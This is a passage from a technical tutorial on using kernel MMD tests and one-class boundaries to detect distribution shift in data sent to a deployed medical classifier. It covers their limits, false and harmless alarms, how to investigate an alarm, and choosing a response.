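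These results are for single images. A batch test can add up small differences across images, so it may still detect a shift that training has weakened but not erased. Some difference does seem to remain after training, since in 38 of 40 runs with ordinary training, unfamiliar images had, on average, more of their feature vector outside the main class directions than familiar ones did. A Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth gives those directions little weight, but the analyst could add the length of that part of the vector as a separate feature.

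The choice of features also affects how well the test detects shifts in batches. When Guille-Escuret and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10.1 test with features from a network trained with labels, the rejection rate with 200 images in each sample fell from 70 to 31 per cent. A hospital can therefore test general-purpose features alongside those of its diagnostic model. This requires running a second network on every image and makes the test more sensitive to harmless differences in image style.

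### High dimension

Even if the features contain the shift, many unchanged features can hide it. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* examines what happens as the number of features, d, grows while the problem stays equally hard. The paper treats problems as equally hard if they have the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. Moving the mean of just one feature by 1 keeps this divergence constant as d grows. Some earlier experiments moved the mean of every feature, which made the problem easier as d grew and hid the loss of power.

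For independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and a difference in means of length Δ, the paper's approximation is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2\,(1 + 2/\sigma^2)^{d/2+1}} .$$

The median heuristic sets σ² to about 2d, so the squared MMD for a fixed shift falls roughly as 1/d as the number of features d grows. If one feature shifts by 1, the squared MMD is 0.028 with ten features and 0.0003 with 1,000. The noise in the estimate also falls, but more slowly. With 100 samples per side, the squared MMD is about 11 times the standard deviation that the estimate has when the two distributions are equal if there are ten features, but only 1.1 times if there are 1,000. Raising that ratio back to 11 takes about ten times as many samples.

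The choice of kernel only partly explains these misses. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* proves that, for differences in means, the Gaussian MMD test has as much power as t-tests designed for high dimensions. Its power is also the same for any bandwidth above the median. When the changed feature isn't known in advance, the test has to allow for chance variation in every feature. The simplest remedy is to embed fewer features, such as the leading principal components, but this may discard the one that changes.

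Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, learn which differences matter from the data. Their kernel is

$$k(x, y) = \big[(1 - \epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x), \phi(y)) + \epsilon\big]\, q(x, y),$$

where φ is a neural network and κ and q are simple kernels, such as Gaussians. They train φ to maximise the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which makes the test as powerful as possible for large samples. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, the result can be sensitive to different features in different regions of the data. To avoid fitting chance differences, they train the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest.

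Learning a kernel is hard to transfer to the one-class test because the analyst has no unfamiliar batch to train on, which is also the problem with choosing a bandwidth. The analyst could learn a new kernel for each test batch, but a kernel trained to separate a batch from the training data makes even a familiar batch look unusual. The threshold would remain valid only if every held-out hospital went through the same process. With 19 held-out hospitals, each test would require 20 rounds of training and 20 new boundaries. Half of each batch would also be needed to train the kernel.

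A test can also compare more than the mean embeddings. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, Santoro and Panaretos (2025) also use the kernel covariance, which describes how the samples' images in the RKHS vary and covary along its directions. They treat each dataset as a Gaussian distribution in that space and compare the two Gaussians with a likelihood ratio. The table shows how often their test and an MMD test that combines several bandwidths rejected equality of the two distributions, with 100 samples in each dataset.

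| Change | Features | Likelihood-ratio test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of two features moved by 1 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| | 500 | 77% | 72% |
| | 1,500 | 34% | 35% |
| Variance of five features tripled | 50 | 100% | 99% |
| | 500 | 99% | 45% |
| | 1,500 | 83% | 17% |

The gain is large for changes in variance but disappears for the shift in means at 1,500 features. It probably comes from how the statistic weights directions, not from the covariance alone. If the analyst represented each dataset by its covariance alone, the inner products would be averages of k(x, y)². For a Gaussian kernel, this is equivalent to an ordinary mean embedding with a bandwidth smaller by a factor of √2. The likelihood ratio also divides by the variance in each direction, so a small change counts for more where the data normally vary little.

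The statistic could replace the MMD in a nearest-neighbour rule, although its power in that role is unknown. The time needed to compute it grows with the cube of the total number of samples. Two datasets of 1,000 patients each would require about 8 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 4 × 10⁶ kernel evaluations for the MMD.

### A few foreign samples in a familiar batch

If a share e of the batch comes from a foreign distribution F and the rest from a familiar distribution P, the batch's embedding is

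$$\mu = (1 - e)\,\mu_P + e\,\mu_F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert \mu - \mu_P \rVert = e \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(P, F) .$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD never exceeds √2, so replacing 1 per cent of the batch moves its embedding by at most 0.014. For a batch drawn from N(0, 1), the embedding's sampling error is larger than this until the batch has about 2,100 samples.

Larger batches solve this problem for a two-sample test but not for the one-class test, because the boundary also has to allow for differences between hospitals. In the running example with five training hospitals, the threshold for a very large batch is a squared distance of 0.041. A batch from the middle hospital stays below that threshold even if a fault records a sixth of its values as 999. A per-sample detector would flag the first such value.

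Running both kinds of detector is therefore worthwhile, but splitting the allowed false-alarm rate equally between them roughly doubles the number of held-out distributions the one-class test needs. If the foreign samples probably arrived together, for instance from one clinic or on one day, the analyst can also test each such subset separately, though this means smaller batches and more tests.

Neither detector helps much when the foreign samples look ordinary. If 10 per cent of a batch comes from the sixth hospital, the batch's embedding moves by only 0.025, and the individual values are not unusual enough for a per-sample detector to flag.

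### Mixtures of familiar distributions

The same equation implies that the embedding of a mixture of two distributions lies on the line segment between their embeddings. Balls and half-spaces are convex, so they contain the whole segment between any two of their points. If the test accepts two distributions, it therefore accepts any mixture of them too. The centre of the three-hospital ball is the embedding of an equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), although no training dataset looked like that mixture. A sign of such a mixture is a batch with two visible groups and an unusually low distance from the centre.

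Accepting the mixture may be harmless. If the two hospitals' patients and their correct labels are unchanged, a fixed model's error rate on the mixture is the average of its error rates at the two hospitals. But quite different distributions can also lie close to the mixture. Suppose a noisy instrument at the middle hospital adds errors with variance 1, so its readings follow N(0, 2). The squared distance of this distribution from the centre is only 0.0016, well inside the boundary at 0.1405. If patients are sick when their true value exceeds 0, a model that applies this threshold to the noisy readings misclassifies a quarter of the patients.

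A second-level kernel can exclude the mixture, but only with a carefully chosen bandwidth γ. At γ = 0.3, the curved boundary still accepts the mixture. At γ = 0.25, it narrowly excludes the mixture and still accepts N(0.5, 1), an ordinary hospital between two of the training ones. By γ = 0.2, it excludes N(0.5, 1) too. Choosing γ this precisely requires many held-out hospitals. The nearest-neighbour rule does not help, because the mixture is 0.19 from N(0, 1), much closer than the training hospitals are to each other. If the records show where each patient came from, splitting the batch by source is easier and more reliable.

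### A boundary that is too wide

When the training distributions are very diverse, the boundary has to include a lot of space between them, which is why the three-hospital ball accepts N(0, 4). If the hospitals fall into known types, such as adult and children's hospitals, the analyst can fit a separate boundary to each type. But each boundary then uses data from fewer hospitals, so its threshold is less certain.

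Contaminated training data can make the test miss the same contamination in new data. Suppose a sixth training hospital has entered 999, its code for a missing value, for every patient. If ν is too small to exclude any hospital, the ball has to contain this dataset's embedding. Because the ball is convex, it also contains the embedding of every mixture of this dataset with the other hospitals' data, so such a mixture passes whether 999 makes up 20 or 80 per cent of its values.

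Raising ν is a crude way to exclude a faulty training dataset. With the five hospitals of the running example plus the faulty one, the faulty hospital has a weight of 0.49, and ν has to exceed 0.34 before the cap on the weights pushes it outside the ball. Even then, it keeps the maximum weight and still pulls the centre towards itself. It works better to check the MMDs between training datasets and inspect any dataset that is far from all the others. The analyst should remove a dataset only after finding an error in it, because an unusual but genuine hospital is evidence of how much hospitals vary.

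Contamination can also spoil the threshold. With 19 held-out hospitals and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the threshold is the highest held-out score, so one faulty dataset can set it and make the test nearly useless. With 39, the threshold is the second-highest score, and one faulty dataset raises it only slightly, but this requires 20 more hospitals.

### Why no test detects every shift

A better kernel or boundary can improve the test's power against some changes, but no test has high power against all of them. Suppose a batch of 100 comes from a familiar hospital, except that each sample has a 0.1 per cent chance of being foreign. With a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 per cent, the batch contains no foreign samples and is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. A test that raises false alarms on 5 per cent of this hospital's batches can therefore detect the change at most

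$$0.905 \times 0.05 + 0.095 \approx 14\%$$

of the time, whatever method it uses. For any batch size, there is a foreign share small enough to keep the detection rate close to the false-alarm rate.

A test can also miss shifts because a finite sample does not fully determine what is familiar. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) analyse detectors that learn only from familiar data and classify one input at a time. They prove that reliable detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many familiar distributions, and an input that is unfamiliar under one may be familiar under another. Giving the detector as much data as each case requires does not remove this obstacle.

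Detection becomes possible under further assumptions, such as a gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For the one-class test, the corresponding assumption would be that every unfamiliar hospital is at least a certain MMD from every familiar one. The analyst cannot check this without data from unfamiliar hospitals.

The analyst can measure the test's power against simulated changes, like those that can guide the choice of bandwidth. These changes should be applied to familiar datasets that were not used to fit the test or set its threshold. The test's power against a given change is the share of altered batches it flags at the batch size used in practice.

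### Batches chosen to pass

The false-alarm guarantee applies to familiar batches drawn the same way as the calibration batches. It does not protect against someone who selects a batch to look familiar. A hospital that wants to pass could submit only the patients who resemble those in the training data. With a half-space, it would only need to choose patients whose fitted function values are near the maximum. With the ball around the five training hospitals, a sender could fill a sixth of a large batch with any inputs, take the rest from the middle hospital, and still pass.

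Guille-Escuret and colleagues used an MMD test to detect images altered to fool a classifier. With 20 images, the test separated altered from normal batches with an AUROC of 0.99 using features from the network trained without labels, compared with 0.58 using features from the network trained with labels. But the images were not altered to evade the MMD test. Someone who knows the kernel and the boundary can try to design a batch that passes it.

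The most direct defence is for the analyst, not the sender, to draw the batch at random from the hospital's complete records. The analyst needs access to those records and some way to confirm that they are complete.

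## False and harmless alarms, and how to investigate them

If the test flags a batch from a familiar distribution, it has raised a false alarm, and the analyst should look for a fault in the test or in the sampling. An alarm can also be correct but harmless, because the model may still work well on an unfamiliar batch. Mismatched batch sizes, repeated testing and several data collection habits raise the rate of false alarms.

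### Dependent samples

Frames from one video resemble each other, as do scans of one patient, so 500 of them reveal less about a hospital than 500 independent samples would. Let $\delta_i = \varphi(x_i) - \mu$ be the deviation of sample i from the true embedding, let V be the average of $\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$, and let r be the average correlation between the feature maps of two different samples, which is the average of $\langle\delta_i, \delta_j\rangle$ divided by V. The squared error of the embedding averages these products over all n² pairs:

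$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu - \mu\rVert^2 = \frac{nV + n(n-1)\,rV}{n^2} = \frac{V}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big).$$

Independent samples have an error of V/n, so the dependent batch is as accurate as an independent one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With 500 samples and an average correlation of r = 0.05, the effective sample size is 500/25.95, or about 19. Adding more samples with the same average correlation never raises it above 1/r = 20.

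In the running example, the 5 per cent threshold for 500 independent samples is a squared distance of about 0.044. If the dependent samples behave like 19 independent ones, roughly a quarter of familiar batches exceed that threshold.

To estimate r, the analyst needs several videos from the same hospital. If a is the average similarity between different frames of the same video and b is the average similarity between frames of different videos, then r = (a − b)/(1 − b). For a = 0.598 and b = 0.577, r is about 0.05, so a difference of only 0.021 in average similarity is enough to reduce 500 frames to the equivalent of 19 independent ones.

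A longer recording does help if the correlation fades with time. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2019), in *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu - \mu\rVert^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \frac{t}{n}\Big)\varrho_t\Big),$$

where $\varrho_t$ is the size of the covariance in the RKHS between samples t steps apart. *Estimation of time series by Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2026) uses the same measure of dependence. If $\varrho_t$ always equals r, the bracket is 1 + (n − 1)r again. If it falls by 5 per cent with each frame, 500 frames have the same bound as 13 independent ones, but 5,000 frames have the same bound as 129.

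The analyst can avoid the error by taking one frame from each video, or by calibrating on batches with the same number of videos and frames per video as the test batch.

### Sorted batches and tidy training data

Suppose the middle hospital stores its records by diagnosis, with sick patients first, and an analyst tests the first 500. If patients are sick when their measurement exceeds 0, the batch contains only positive values. Its squared distance from the centre of the five-hospital ball is about 0.194, nearly five times the large-batch threshold of 0.041, even though the hospital's full records are familiar. Sorting records by date causes a milder version of this problem. Drawing the batch at random from the complete file prevents both problems.

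Training data can also be more uniform than the data the model receives in use. Hospitals in a research study may follow one protocol, exclude blurred scans and recruit similar patients, while the hospitals that later use the model do none of this. Holding out some of the study hospitals won't reveal the problem, because they followed the protocol too. In the running example, the large-batch threshold accepts means between −0.475 and 0.475. If the means of ordinary hospitals outside the study are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the test flags 52 per cent of them instead of 5.

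### Shifts that leave the model's accuracy unchanged

If a hospital saves its scans at a lower resolution or in a compressed format, every feature vector may shift slightly in the same direction. Averaging over a large batch reduces the noise but not this shift, so the test can detect it even if no prediction changes.

Changed class proportions can be harmless too. If three-quarters of the middle hospital's patients are sick instead of half, and patients within each class look the same as before, the squared distance from the centre rises from 0.001 to 0.049. A large batch then causes an alarm, but a model that classifies every value above 0 as sick is still right about every patient. The change is harmless only if the model is equally accurate on both classes. If a model is right about 95 per cent of healthy patients and 70 per cent of sick ones, its accuracy falls from 92.5 to 85 per cent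 when the share of sick patients rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how often detectors raise harmless alarms. They tested pretrained networks that classify the rows of a table, using batches of 128 samples from 14 shifted datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. An MMD test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on unshifted data raised an alarm in every run on five of the seven harmless shifts. On one of these, a set of income records, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

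The MMD test compared each batch with a single familiar distribution. A one-class boundary around many training sources should raise fewer harmless alarms, but only for the kinds of variation those sources include.

### Why distance does not measure lost accuracy

A model's accuracy changes only if probability moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, or if the correct answers change. The MMD responds to probability moving anywhere, so it can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't changed.

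In one special case the distance does limit the damage. Let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, such as the probability that its answer is wrong. Suppose that ℓ belongs to the RKHS and that the relation between inputs and correct answers is the same under P and Q. The average of any function in the RKHS is its inner product with the mean embedding, an identity that Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier also use, so

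$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(X) - \mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(X)\big| = \big|\langle \ell,\ \mu_Q - \mu_P\rangle\big| \le \lVert\ell\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q).$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For example, suppose the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time at its decision threshold of 0 and less often further away, with $\ell(x) = 0.3\,e^{-x^2/2}$. At bandwidth 1, this function is 0.3 times the kernel centred at 0, so its norm is 0.3. The table compares two hospitals with the middle hospital, where the error rate is 21.2 per cent.

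| Hospital | MMD from N(0, 1) | Largest change the bound allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth hospital, N(0, 0.25) | 0.246 | 7.4 points | 26.8%, up 5.6 points |
| Twice the usual spread, N(0, 4) | 0.307 | 9.2 points | 13.4%, down 7.8 points |

The more distant hospital is the one where the model works better, because fewer of its patients are close to the decision threshold.

The bound is hard to use in practice because the analyst would need labels to learn ℓ and its norm. The norm may also be infinite. At bandwidth 1, this happens if the error rate has a Gaussian-shaped peak with a standard deviation of 0.71 or less. It also happens if the error rate jumps at some value, because such a function is outside the RKHS.

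### Repeating the test on parts of the batch

The analyst should start with checks that need no labels. The easiest is to repeat the test on random halves of the batch, using the threshold for the smaller size. If nearly every half causes an alarm, a few odd samples are probably not responsible. This doesn't prove that the hospital is unfamiliar, because every half shares any fault in how the batch was drawn.

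The unbiased squared MMD between two random halves of the batch should be close to zero. If it is much larger between the earlier and later halves in recorded order, the samples are dependent, someone sorted the file, or the source changed partway through.

After that, the analyst can test each scanner, ward or age group separately. An alarm for only one scanner suggests an equipment problem. Each subgroup needs its own threshold, set using data from the same subgroup at held-out hospitals, because an ordinary children's ward may look unfamiliar when compared with whole hospitals.

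### Finding the samples behind the alarm

The witness function is the difference between the batch's embedding and the centre of the boundary, evaluated at a single input:

$$f(x) = \hat\mu_Q(x) - c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(x_j, x) - \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\hat\mu_i(x).$$

The function f is positive where the batch has more samples than expected from the centre and negative where it has fewer. The average of f over the batch, minus its weighted average over the training datasets, equals the batch's squared distance from the centre, so the value of f at each sample shows how much that sample contributes to the alarm.

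For the sixth hospital and the five-hospital ball, f is 0.215 at 0, 0.060 at ±1 and −0.090 at ±2, so the batch has too many values near 0 and too few near ±2. A list of the batch's samples would mainly show the excess, because the missing patients are not in the batch. The analyst should therefore also evaluate f on the training samples and look at those where f is lowest.

With images, the analyst can sort the batch by f and inspect the 20 or so with the highest values. If they all have the same black border, the cause is probably a change in file processing. If they show a disease that is rare in the training data, the model needs a closer check. When the embedding uses features from a neural network, the cause of the high values may not be visible in the images.

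### Comparing class proportions

If only the class proportions have changed, the analyst can estimate the new proportions from the model's predictions. Suppose the model detects 90 per cent of sick patients and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy ones. If it classifies 39 per cent of the batch as sick, the true share of sick patients, p, satisfies 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.39, so p is 40 per cent.

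To check whether the changed proportions of sick and healthy patients explain the alarm, the analyst can average the two groups' training embeddings with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the batch lies about as close to this mixture as a familiar batch would, the changed proportions are enough to explain the alarm. The analyst can then calculate the model's expected accuracy at the new hospital from its accuracy on each class.

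A model that outputs probabilities may still need a correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes one that requires no retraining. The analyst multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's new proportion to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The method assumes that patients within each class look the same as before, so the corrected probabilities can be misleading if the scanner has also changed.

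### Labelling a small sample

Only labels show directly whether the model still works. If its accuracy was 90 per cent in training, the accuracy measured on 100 random samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03 .$$

With 100 labelled cases, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent is more than three standard errors. If the analyst concludes that accuracy has fallen when the model gets 84 or fewer cases right, a model that is still 90 per cent accurate fails this check 4 per cent of the time, and one that is 80 per cent accurate fails it 87 per cent of the time. A model that is 85 per cent accurate fails only 43 per cent of the time, and detecting a fall to 85 per cent as reliably as a fall to 80 per cent takes about 350 labels.

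The analyst has to choose the samples to label at random. Labelling those with the highest witness values is a good way to find errors, much as Rabanser and colleagues checked the images that looked newest, but it doesn't give the accuracy on the whole batch. If the labelled samples are dependent, the standard error is larger than 3 points. The analyst should also compare the result with the range of accuracies at held-out hospitals, because accuracy at some familiar hospitals may be well below the average of 90 per cent.

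The unlabelled samples can make the estimate more precise. In prediction-powered inference, the analyst predicts from the model's confidence whether each answer is right, then uses the labelled samples to correct the predictions. If the predictions correlate at 0.6 with the truth, the standard error for 100 labels can fall from 3 points to about 2.4. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to true and false positive rates and to labelled and unlabelled data with different distributions. For continuous monitoring, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average loss has risen too far above its normal level, while limiting the false-alarm rate.

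### Estimating accuracy without labels

When labels are expensive or arrive months later, the analyst can try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar samples below it equals the model's known error rate. The estimated accuracy on the new batch is the share of its samples above that threshold. The estimate is often too high after a natural shift, because models can be confident about inputs unlike any they have seen.

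Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) added a distance check to accuracy estimation in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*. They computed each sample's average distance to its 25 nearest training samples in feature space, and counted the sample as wrong if that distance exceeded the 99th percentile for familiar samples of the same class. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for five of their tasks.

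| Task | Confidence only | With the distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue from a different site | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Lymph-node slides with different staining | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Animals photographed by cameras in new places | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches, after training on photographs | 46.0 | 26.2 |

The check improved the estimates on most tasks. It did worse on the animal photographs, where the familiar validation data lacked some of the classes. An estimate that is off by 1 point can still reveal a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, but an error of 18 or 26 points could hide it. Without labels, the analyst doesn't know how large the error is at the new hospital.

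Newer methods have similar limits. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the POT method estimated the error rate of radar detectors, usually to within 10 percentage points, a margin as large as the fall in the example. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that performance estimators commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. It tries to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together, because a real hospital may have both.

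Other methods test for harm without estimating accuracy. They look for disagreement among plausible versions of a model, on the idea that the training data constrain its answers less where it is likely to fail. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called D3M, which samples many plausible versions of a network's last layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model. D3M raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with familiar batches. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths, then monitored it on later records. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other tests. With batches of 50, D3M detected a harmful change in microscope slides 99 per cent of the time, but a harmful change between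 heart-disease datasets only 69 per cent of the time, with large differences between runs.

*When to Trust a PFN* proposes CALD, which briefly retrains a model's final layers to contradict the model's own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a labelled familiar set. This is easier when the new batch lies away from the familiar data in feature space, so CALD raises an alarm when the loss on the familiar set is unusually low. The next table averages the results Nguyen and colleagues report for seven harmless and seven harmful shifts.

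| Method | Alarms on harmless shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 83% | 94% |
| Highest class probability | 55% | 95% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 65% |
| CALD with the network TabPFN | 53% | 77% |
| CALD with the network TabICL | 43% | 95% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination in the table, but it still raises an alarm on more than 40% of harmless shifts. It does only modestly better than the model's highest class probability. The researchers also chose its learning rates using data they knew to be shifted, which a user would not have.

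### Regions of competence

A model may work on part of an unfamiliar batch even if it fails on the rest. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) scored each input and accepted it if its score was below the 95th percentile of scores for familiar data. The study trained classifiers on all but one source of images, tested them on the remaining source, and ran 2,592 combinations of tasks, classifiers and scores. The table gives median results for one of the better scores, the distance to the nearest training samples.

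| Images | New inputs accepted | Accuracy gain from rejecting the others | Accuracy on accepted inputs, compared with familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, different artistic styles | 66% | 11 points | equal |
| OfficeHome, everyday objects | 82% | 8 points | 13 points lower |
| TerraIncognita, wild animals | 37% | 32 points | 8 points lower |
| SVIRO, car interiors | 28% | 4 points | equal |

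Rejecting inputs helped in all four cases, but the model was not always as accurate on the accepted inputs as on familiar data. With one of the scores, a stricter threshold chosen to recover that accuracy usually did so, but it accepted few inputs and sometimes still failed. Classifiers designed to cope with new sources were no more accurate on accepted inputs than an ordinary classifier. The approach assumes that the shift is mild and that the error rate rises with the score. A distance score would accept nearly the whole batch from the sixth hospital, including the patients near the decision threshold whom the model misclassifies.

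### Choosing a response

If dependent or badly selected samples caused the alarm, the analyst should draw a better batch and test again. If the data come from an unfamiliar hospital, what to do next depends mainly on the labelled sample.

- **Proceed** if accuracy is acceptable overall and in every important subgroup. Once the hospital has passed this check, the analyst can add its data to the training distributions, so that similar hospitals cause fewer alarms. The boundary then needs refitting and the threshold needs recalibrating.
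- **Abstain** if a wrong prediction could do serious harm and labels are not yet available. Staff can make the decisions themselves on all inputs, or only on those outside a region of competence if labels show that the model is reliable within it.
- **Collect more labels** if 100 are too few to settle the question, or if the witness function points to a subgroup that the random sample hardly covers.
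- **Retrain** if labels confirm a loss of accuracy that new class proportions or a repaired scanner setting cannot correct. If the embedding uses the model's own features, retraining changes every dataset's embedding, so the old boundary and threshold no longer apply.
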